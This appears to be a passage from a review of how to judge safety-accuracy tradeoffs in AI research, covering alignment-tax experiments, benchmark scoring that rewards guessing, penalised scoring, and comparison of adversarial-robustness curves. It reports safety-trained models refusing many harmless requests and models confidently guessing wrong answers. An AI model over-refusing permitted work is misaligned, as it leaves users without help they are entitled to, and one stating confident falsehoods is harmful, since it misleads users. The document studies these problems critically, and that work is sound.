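Plaut trained four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for both at once. Each model learned from pairs of earlier attempts at a task, in which one attempt had scored better than the other. Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety came with lower helpfulness, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2=0.77$). Models trained for both goals at once still fell near that line.

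Safe agents can still be helpful. An agent that looks up the missing information before acting can score 3 on both measures, and the training data included successful attempts by more capable models. GPT-5, for example, averaged 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, whereas Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.39 and 2.25 before the extra training. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across the attempts in the training data, so the scoring rules alone don't explain the line.

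The training method may be at fault, or the models may have had too few examples of attempts that were good in both ways. The combined training used much less data than the other kinds, and Plaut tested only one method and one benchmark. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that this method did not teach the models the better strategies, but not that small models cannot learn them.

### Can the tax be negative?

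*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety methods make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies adopted largely because it makes models more useful. GPT-4 with this training is safer and much more useful than the version trained only to predict text.

In this training, people reward answers for being helpful as well as harmless. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that training for helpfulness alone might produce an even more capable model. The essay's writers replied that the method inherently improves both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the dispute is partly about what "alignment tax" means.

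Safety training can appear to raise or lower a model's score depending on which model it is compared with. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B averaged 56.31% on the three reasoning benchmarks. That is almost 16 points above the Qwen model it was built from, but seven points below its own average before the safety training. The 16-point gain came from the earlier training in reasoning, not from the safety training.

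A convincing example of safety training improving capabilities would be a model that becomes both safer and more capable than an otherwise identical model without the training. None of the apparent examples quite meets this standard.

- Llama3.1-8B gained on mathematics and truthfulness in the experiment of Zhu and colleagues, but the preference data rewarded helpfulness as well as safety.
- The 14-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues became much safer and gained half a point on average, but it also practised mathematics and programming.
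- The model that Xie and colleagues trained with a small set of added parameters had only safety examples and gained 1.4 points. Most of this gain came from about ten more correct answers on GPQA, which could be luck.

The last result is still good evidence that safety training can leave scores on reasoning benchmarks almost unchanged. To find out whether it can raise them, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same helpful conversations and reasoning problems. One copy would also get safety examples, and the other would get the same number of harmless requests with ordinary answers. Repeating the training several times would show whether a difference of a point or two was more than chance.

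Another commenter on the essay pointed out that even if the tax were negative, with safety research improving AI systems on average, the easiest powerful system to build could still be a dangerous one. This matters less to a conference reviewer, who is usually judging whether one method makes one model better or worse.

### Lost ability or refused questions?

Benchmarks normally count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a lower score doesn't always mean a model has become less able. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before safety training. Afterwards it refuses ten questions, eight of which it used to get right, and its correct answers on the other 90 fall from 72 to 63. Its score has fallen by 17 points, eight because of refusals and nine because of new mistakes.

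Refusals can account for much of a drop in a benchmark score. Counting blocked questions as failures lowered Claude Fable 5's GPQA score by almost 38 points, although a separate filter, rather than the model's training, caused those blocks.

Some of the losses in reasoning models may have a similar cause. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 100%. Xie and colleagues found that it often used stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They think these phrases also explain why its answers to mathematics problems no longer resembled those it gave before the training. If so, part of the fall in its MATH-500 score, from 81.4% to 10.2%, came from refusals.

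But refusals probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. With R1-ACT, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless questions but lost about 37 points of reasoning accuracy, while with STAR-1 it answered only 49.2% and lost 17 points. If refusals were the main cause, the model that refused more would probably have lost more accuracy.

Some wrong answers may also have been unfinished, because Xie and colleagues limited the thinking and answer together to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Before any safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while an ordinary Qwen model of similar size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model may have reached this limit on many questions.

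Over-refusal can also get much worse while reasoning scores hardly change. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests before safety training and 47.67% after it. A version also trained to answer harmless requests refused 22.33%. The reasoning scores that show a tax of 0.68 points seem to come from the version that refused 47.67%, since the safety scores reported with them match that version's. By the paper's definition, this model had almost no tax, but many users would find it much less useful.

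Authors can show how refusals and unfinished answers affect a model's benchmark score by reporting how many questions it refused or left unfinished, and its accuracy on the rest. They should compare that accuracy with the original model's accuracy on the same questions, because a model that refuses the hardest questions is left with easier ones and will look more accurate.

Models can also keep an ability but use it less readily. Zhu and colleagues gave their preference-trained model a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces, and it answered the first question correctly. When they then asked it to list the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and ranked car colours by general popularity. It gave the right order when they added "According to the above passage" to the request.

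The preference data contained only single exchanges, so the model got no practice using earlier parts of a conversation. As the strength of preference training rose from 0.5 to 2, Qwen's score for follow-up questions fell from 7.53 to 5.58 out of 10. When the researchers gave a Qwen model more training on longer conversations beforehand, its score fell only from 7.48 to 7.06.

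## Do accuracy scores penalise honesty?

Most accuracy scores do penalise honesty. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. A method that teaches the model to admit uncertainty can therefore lower its score even if the model knows as much as before.

### Why guessing pays

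OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it guessed for 3,650 people, it would get about ten birthdays right and the other 3,640 wrong. A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that article, proves that the same holds for any question with all-or-nothing marking. Some answer must have a small chance of being right, so giving it scores above zero on average, while abstaining always scores zero. Letting the model search for information doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search fails.

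"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that are influential or appear on influential leaderboards. Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which a model that says it can't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a faulty fix.

The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with factual errors.

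Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. The correct answer to many questions in the bias benchmark BBQ is that nobody can tell from the information given. But BBQ is on a separate safety leaderboard, and Kalai and colleagues were interested in the scores that developers advertise.

They argue that this marking helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, after training meant to prevent it. Their argument is based on incentives, since developers want high scores and guessing raises them. They did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules to see whether one became more honest.

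### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. To see why this works, suppose the model has a probability $c$ of being right. Its average score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

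Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives

$$c(1-t) > (1-c)\,t$$

The term $-ct$ cancels from both sides, which leaves $c > t$. The model therefore does best by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
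| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

A model with 60% confidence should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the others. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. One of Kalai and colleagues' additions is to state the confidence threshold for answering openly. A hidden penalty favours cautious models if it is high and bold ones if it is low, but a model that knows the threshold can adjust to it.

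OpenAI wants the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, to penalise wrong answers. It argues that a separate hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of accuracy tests still reward guessing.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are scores calculated from them, in points per 100 questions.

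| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score at a 50% threshold | −4 | −51 |
| Score at a 75% threshold | −56 | −201 |
| Score at a 90% threshold | −212 | −651 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. But gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher with any of the three penalties, because it gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones.

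A break-even threshold shows how large the penalty must be to reverse the ranking. Write $\Delta C$ for the right answers that the more cautious model gives up and $\Delta W$ for the wrong answers it avoids. It scores higher when the threshold is above

$$t^{*} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta W}$$

The formula has the same form as the one for the break-even attack rate for image classifiers. Here it gives 2 / 51, or about 4%. o4-mini is the better choice on this test only for someone who would rather have an answer with about a 4% chance of being right than no answer.

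The penalised scores are rough because OpenAI's comparison had no stated thresholds. Either model might have answered fewer questions if its instructions had included a nine-point penalty. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain. Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini's two-point deficit in accuracy is no evidence that it has less knowledge than o4-mini, because it left 52 of every hundred questions unanswered and could have closed the gap by guessing on those and getting two right.

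OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which first presented the test, reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, declined to answer more often than two models that don't. It suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise questions it can't answer. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, almost never declined, so reasoning does not guarantee that a model will decline such questions.

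### The leading models of autumn 2026

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The test covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search.

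The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. A model that always abstains scores 0. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate",

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer. The calculation leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

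The table combines the leaderboard with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures. The Claude models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
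| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4.5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard but ties with Gemini 4 Argon on net score, because it gives 20 more right answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, although it is ten points less accurate than Fable 5.1.

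OpenAI's newest models often guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a reader who saw only that ranking would not know how often it guesses.

The rates depend on the questions as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the previous version of the test. A month later the rate was 4%, but the firm had meanwhile removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, which may explain part of the fall. Small differences between models tested on different versions therefore mean little.

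On that earlier version, Argon was also five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model. Google released Argon anyway, so developers evidently don't base every decision on accuracy on factual questions.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives some credit for abstaining. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Argon earns 9.6 of these 15 points, and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. This is a small step towards what OpenAI asked for, but most of the index still comes from tests that give no separate credit for admitting uncertainty. The firm's *Decision Index v2.1* also includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine all-or-nothing benchmarks, with an added option to decline.

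### Objections to penalised scores

Kalai and colleagues concede that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but that harm varies with the question, the use and the user. They argue that marking can still be objective if the instructions state the threshold, even one picked at random.

The choice of threshold matters more for some models than for others. For OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA, every threshold above 4% gives the same ranking. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Argon at a threshold of 50%, but Argon moves ahead at about 53%. Argon also overtakes Gemini 4 Carbon at around 80%, because Argon makes fewer than half as many errors. A user who needs answers to be right nine times out of ten should prefer Argon, although its net score is eight points lower than Carbon's. In close comparisons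 like these, a single penalised score is as incomplete as a single accuracy score, because the ranking depends on the threshold.

A model can also abstain too often. One that answers every question with "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of 0%. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A paper that reports only a lower hallucination rate doesn't show whether the model still answers questions it could get right, just as a paper that reports only how many harmful requests a model refuses doesn't show whether it also refuses harmless ones.

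The net score is a partial remedy because it rewards right answers, but a model that declines every question can still do well on a hard test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero when Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark. GPT-5, for example, got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, for a net score of about −10, while a model that declined every question would have scored zero. GPT-5 may still be more useful than such a model in practice, because the benchmark consists of hard questions and people also ask many easy ones.

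Abstaining well also requires a model to judge how likely it is to be right. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to estimate whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often good at estimating their chances of being right after learning to predict text, but later training can make them worse at it. They leave open whether existing models would adjust their behaviour correctly to a stated threshold.

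Users may prefer a guess to no answer, but this objection has the least evidence for or against it. WildBench's grading instructions suggest that its designers thought a flawed answer was often better than none, but the instructions are not a study of what users want. Whether users prefer a guess probably depends on how easily they can check it. A programmer who can run a suggested repair through automated tests loses little if it fails, so a threshold of 10% might be reasonable. A nurse asking about a drug dose can't safely test the answer and would want a threshold close to 100%.

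A model could also give a response between a confident guess and silence, such as saying that a birthday is probably in autumn or asking which of two people with the same name the user means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore such differences. Under their rule, a wrong guess with a clear warning loses as many points as one without, although the warning might stop the user from relying on the guess.

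### Judging an honesty method that lowers accuracy

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for managing such tradeoffs. The break-even threshold provides a simple framework for abstention. It requires only the shares of questions the model got right, got wrong and left unanswered before and after training, which authors will usually already have.

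Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong (the numbers are invented). After training, it gets 54 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 36. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of six points and miss the 30 fewer wrong answers. The model would have got six of those 36 questions right, so the break-even threshold, above which an answer is worth giving, is 6 / 36, or about 17%. Most people who ask factual questions would want an answer to be more likely than that to be right, so the trained model would serve them better.

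A reviewer can also use the threshold to check whether the model tends to skip questions it would have got wrong. If the original model had skipped 36 questions at random, it would have given up about 22 right answers and avoided about 14 wrong ones. Its break-even threshold would have been 60%, the same as its original accuracy. If a method's threshold is near 60%, the model is answering fewer questions but choosing which to skip about as well as chance would.

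To find out whether the model has also lost knowledge, researchers can retest it with instructions to answer every question. If it gets about 60 right, the six-point loss came from the scoring rule. If it still gets only 54 right, it probably knows less than before, and the reviewer can treat the loss like any other alignment tax. The same test works for mathematics problems, where a model trained to be cautious might either give up too early or make more mistakes.

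The comparison should also include, as a simple baseline, the original model instructed to answer only when it is, say, 75% confident. If that instruction alone avoids as many wrong answers while losing the same number of right ones, the new training has added nothing on this test.

Some honesty methods will still deserve criticism for the accuracy they lose. If a method gave up 20 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, its break-even threshold would be 67%. Researchers proposing it would have to explain who would prefer no answer to one with a 67% chance of being right.

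## How two tradeoff curves can be compared fairly

To compare two sets of clean and robust accuracies, a reviewer can first remove every dominated model, then check whether the rest do better than random mixtures of one another. The reviewer then has to ask whether unequal tuning, a weak attack, extra data or luck could explain the remaining differences.

The CIFAR-10 results of Raghunathan and colleagues make a good test case because they cover nine models with very different balances between accuracy and robustness. The attack used 20 steps and the usual perturbation size. "Extra images" means 500,000 additional photographs without human labels.

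| Model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | no | 93.6% | 45.1% |
| Architecture search | no | 93.2% | 50.1% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
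| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Interpolated adversarial training also uses blends of pairs of images. In architecture search, a program searches for a more robust network design. Robust consistency training uses the extra images only to train the network to give the same answer before and after an attack.

### Removing dominated models

Both versions of robust self-training beat robust consistency training on both scores, so they dominate it. The comparison is fair because all three methods used the same extra images. Both versions also dominate plain adversarial training and plain TRADES, but that comparison is less fair because those two methods had no extra images.

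This test cannot rank the six remaining models. For example, robust self-training with adversarial training is 13.4 points more robust than interpolated adversarial training but 1.8 points less accurate on clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues call such methods "incomparable" because they balance robustness and accuracy differently.

Weak models can also pass the test. The model given ordinary training without extra images passes with 0.8% robust accuracy because the only model with higher clean accuracy has robust accuracy half a percentage point lower.

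### The mixing baseline

A stricter test compares a model with a random mixture of two others. Suppose someone already has interpolated adversarial training (model A) and robust self-training with TRADES (model B). They can send each image to B with probability $q$ and to A otherwise. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two clean accuracies, the mixture's clean accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,C_A + q\,C_B$$

To match the 91.8% of robust self-training with adversarial training, $q$ must be $(93.6-91.8)/(93.6-89.7)$, or about 46%. The mixture's robust accuracy is then at least

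$$0.54\times 45.1 + 0.46\times 63.1 \approx 53.4\%$$

Robust self-training with adversarial training reaches 58.5%, about five points more, so choosing randomly between the other two models could not match it.

The mixture gets at least this much because the attacker has to fool two networks with one altered image. For a given image, let $a(\delta)$ be 1 if model A still gives the right label after the change $\delta$, and 0 if it does not. Define $b(\delta)$ in the same way for model B. If the attacker chooses $\delta$ before the coin toss, the chance of a right answer under the worst change is

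$$\min_{\delta}\bigl[(1-q)\,a(\delta)+q\,b(\delta)\bigr]\;\ge\;(1-q)\min_{\delta}a(\delta)+q\min_{\delta}b(\delta)$$

The inequality holds because $a(\delta)$ and $b(\delta)$ can't be lower than their own minimums, whichever $\delta$ the attacker picks. Averaging the right-hand side over all images gives $(1-q)R_A+qR_B$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the robust accuracies of the two models. On a plot of clean against robust accuracy, this is the straight line between the two models' points.

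A mixture that picks model A or model B at random for each input can have higher robust accuracy than the straight line between the two models on the tradeoff plot. Suppose that lightening an image fools only A and darkening it fools only B. Each model alone has zero robust accuracy on that image, but an even mixture is right half the time whichever change the attacker makes. A new model that is only slightly above the line might therefore still be worse than the mixture, and checking this requires attacking the mixture itself.

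An attacker who can see the result of the coin toss brings the mixture back down to the line. An attacker who can submit the same altered image repeatedly does more damage, because the image will eventually reach a model it fools. *RobustBench* excludes classifiers that make random choices, partly because their answer to the same image can change from one run to the next. A random mixture may therefore be a poor defence, but it is still a useful baseline, and a reviewer can calculate its scores from published figures alone.

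Ordinary training without extra images fails the test. It has 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy. Mixing two other models, one from ordinary training with extra images and one from interpolated adversarial training, can match that clean accuracy with at least 19.5% robust accuracy. Expected accuracy is a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy, so a model below the line between two others is not the best choice at any attack rate. By contrast, robust self-training with adversarial training is the best model in the table when attackers alter between about 14% and 31% of images.

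The result depends on which existing models the reviewer mixes. Using architecture search in place of interpolated adversarial training raises the baseline from 53.4% to 55.3% and cuts the lead from about five points to three. A fair comparison therefore mixes the strongest existing models on either side of the new one.

### Random routing between language models

Language models can be compared with mixing in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' safety tax experiments, s1.1-32B had 56.31% average reasoning accuracy after SafeChain training and gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful questions. Sending about 23% of requests to the version trained on DirectRefusal and the rest to the original model would give the same accuracy but harmful answers to about 47% of those questions, so SafeChain was clearly better than mixing.

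In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) tried to beat random routing with a more selective rule. They used a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a more accurate one, GPT-4.1, to answer multiple-choice questions.

1. The cheap model gives each possible answer a confidence score.
2. If its favourite answer leads all the others by more than a set margin, the system uses that answer.
3. Otherwise, the accurate model chooses among the answers that scored within the margin of the favourite.

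The researchers used 400 questions with known answers to find the smallest margin that kept the expected loss of accuracy, compared with always asking GPT-4.1, below a limit such as ten percentage points. They then tested the system on 284 other questions from TruthfulQA and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits of the questions. The last column shows random routing at the same cost, calculated from the published differences.

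| Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with random routing |
|---|---|---|
| $0.188 | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| $0.234 | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| $0.302 | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| $0.407 | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| $0.521 | 80.6% | 79.0% |

The rule beat random routing by up to 3.1 points but trailed it by 1.1 points at the cheapest setting, where the cheap model often discarded the right answer before the accurate model received the question. Letting the accurate model choose from all the answers put the rule 4.6 points ahead at that setting, for about 10% more money. On MMLU, the rule trailed slightly at both the cheapest and the most expensive settings, and led by at most 1.8 points.

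Overman and Bayati also tested a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. The system chose between two replies, one more helpful and the other safer, and beat random routing by 1.2 to 3.7 points at every setting. A language model judged helpfulness, but for safety the system used severity labels that people had already given the replies. The test therefore shows what such a rule can do with a reliable safety judge, which real systems rarely have.

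These gains are modest for a method designed to choose well. A method with an adjustable balance between two goals can easily fall below the mixing baseline at some settings, and readers won't notice unless the authors plot that baseline.

### Measuring a curve by its area

Researchers often summarize a whole curve with a single number, the hypervolume, which for two scores is an area. They choose a reference point, a pair of low scores that every model should beat. Each model's scores and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) notes that the measure agrees with domination, so a curve cannot have a larger area than one that dominates it.

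Let the reference point be $(c_0, r_0)$. If the undominated models are in order from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest, the area is

$$\sum_i (C_i - c_0)\,(R_i - R_{i-1}), \qquad R_0 = r_0$$

Every point in this area is a pair of minimum requirements, one for safety and one for accuracy, that at least one of the models meets. The reference point therefore determines which users' requirements count.

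The next table compares the two versions of robust self-training, taken as one curve, with interpolated adversarial training and architecture search, taken as another.

| Reference point (clean, robust) | Area for robust self-training | Area for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 5,783 | 4,687 |
| 80%, 40% | 263 | 135 |
| 91%, 40% | 15 | 24 |

Robust self-training wins with the first two reference points and loses with the third. Its TRADES version has 89.7% clean accuracy, so it contributes nothing once the reference point is set at 91%. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example with two invented sets of solutions. The first set leads 44 to 40 when the reference point is (11, 9), but trails 48 to 49 when it is (10, 11).

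*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) still describes hypervolume as highly sensitive to the reference point. A common remedy is to put the point slightly below the worst scores. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts a tenth of each score's range from its lowest value. For the four models above, this gives a reference point of about (89.3, 43.3), and robust self-training has the larger hypervolume, 40 to 27. A fixed formula stops authors from picking a convenient point, although adding one very bad model would still move the point.

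Plotting more points can also increase the area. With a reference point of (80, 40), interpolated adversarial training and robust self-training with TRADES together cover an area of 244. Adding their 46% random mixture as a third point raises the area to 261, even though the mixture is not a new method. Measuring the area under the straight lines between the models would remove this advantage. Because the area only summarizes a curve, a reviewer should also look at the curve itself.

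### How tuning can reverse a result

The figures for plain adversarial training in Raghunathan and colleagues' table are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so they were probably copied. By 2020, other researchers were getting much better results with the same method.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that much of the difference came from when training stopped. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. On new images, it fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet.

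Rice and colleagues compared adversarial training with TRADES, using the same 28-10 network and the same 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. When they kept the best version from partway through training, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had also relied on early stopping. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains from nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

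The best version of the model had been chosen using the test images, which gives a slight unfair advantage. In another experiment, the version was chosen using 1,000 images held back from training, and robust accuracy was 53.1% rather than 53.3%, so choosing fairly makes very little difference to the result.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reproduces the effect on CIFAR-10 for four attack sizes, and it is worse for larger ones. Training for too long would therefore lower a tradeoff curve unevenly, because the most robust settings would lose the most.

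Other settings matter too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that the settings behind more than 20 published methods were highly inconsistent. For example, published papers used 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 for weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. On a 34-10 network, going from the lowest value to the highest raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

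Training two methods with different weight decay can change the result of a domination test. The table shows Pang and colleagues' figures for two methods on the same network, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 for both | 86.14%, 48.72% | 84.50%, 50.94% | Neither dominates |
| 0.0005 for both | 86.07%, 52.19% | 84.04%, 53.83% | Neither dominates |
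| 0.0005 for adversarial training, 0.0002 for TRADES | 86.07%, 52.19% | 84.50%, 50.94% | Adversarial training dominates |

The unequal comparison in the last row is an easy mistake to make. The original TRADES code used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, so someone who copied each group's value would conclude that TRADES was useless.

A controlled comparison shows that such settings still matter. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods, most of them designed to make adversarial training faster. They used the same network design, training schedule and data for every method, and used held-back images to choose the final version of each. Ordinary adversarial training had 85.35% clean accuracy and 44.33% robust accuracy. Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training lowered clean accuracy to 82.36% and raised robust accuracy to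 50.49%. A new method that used averaging could therefore appear six points more robust than a baseline without it, from the averaging alone.

These results weaken the case for robust self-training but don't refute it. Combined with adversarial training, it seems to be 12.7 points more robust than adversarial training alone, but its robust accuracy is less than one point above the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues got by stopping training early. Its advantage in clean accuracy is better supported. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained somewhat larger networks, but none in their main comparison exceeded 88% on clean images, compared with 91.8% for robust self-training.

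The lead over the mixing baseline is less reliable. If better tuning raised the robust accuracy of both models in the mixture by five points, the baseline would rise from 53.4% to 58.4%, almost matching robust self-training's 58.5%. Better tuning might also improve robust self-training, so the lead might not shrink. But one neglected setting can change robust accuracy by five points, so a reviewer shouldn't recommend acceptance because of a five-point lead between networks that different groups tuned. The 8.6-point lead in clean accuracy over robust consistency training is better evidence, because both methods used the same extra images and clean accuracy depends much less on weight decay.

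Some papers tune rival methods more thoroughly than their own. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, keeps its own settings fixed and uses the best settings from a full search for rival methods. Winning under those conditions is convincing, although the search can take a lot of compute.

### Weak attacks

A weak attack can inflate robustness scores and also reverse the ranking of two methods. In Pan and Yao's experiments, a fast method called SSAT scored four points higher than ordinary adversarial training against a ten-step attack (52.40% robust accuracy), but six points lower against the stronger AutoAttack (38.33%).

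*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem between two TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 that used identical settings but different random starting points.

| Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

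With the ten-step attack, the unstable network dominates the regular one, but under AutoAttack it is only about half as robust. The ten-step attack worked poorly on the unstable network because the calculations that guide it no longer pointed towards changes that would fool the network. An attack that tries random changes instead was much more successful.

When $\beta$, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness, was 3, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable at $\beta=1$, and none were at $\beta=6$. A TRADES curve drawn with a weak attack would therefore overstate robustness mainly at its more accurate end, where $\beta$ is low, and make the loss of robustness there look smaller than it is.

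Such errors were common before AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found that one of its four component attacks, used alone, lowered the reported robust accuracy in 45 of 49 cases.

### Different data and network sizes

Extra training images help even when the runs with and without them are each stopped at their best point. On a small network, Rice and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8% by adding 500,000 automatically labelled images.

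An ordinary network used for comparison needs to be trained on the same extra images as the robust one. Robust self-training loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network trained without the extra images, but 4.6 points compared with one trained on them.

Network size makes a smaller difference. Pang and colleagues found that doubling the width of an adversarially trained network added about one point to both clean and robust accuracy, which is still enough for a wider network to dominate a narrower one trained the same way.

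### Too few runs

Many papers report a single training run, which can be misleading when a method sometimes fails. Pan and Yao ran each method three times. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is about what two runs at 47% and one at 3% would give. A single run would probably have shown a respectable result.

Clean accuracy can also vary more than robust accuracy. The method N-FGSM had a standard deviation of 2.34 points on clean accuracy and 0.41 on robust accuracy. Pan and Yao chose the final version of each network by its robust accuracy, which may have kept that score steadier than clean accuracy. A paper that gives a margin of error only for robust accuracy may therefore leave out the larger of the two. Three runs of a method this variable would not be enough to establish that it loses two points less clean accuracy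 than its rivals.

### When the curves cross

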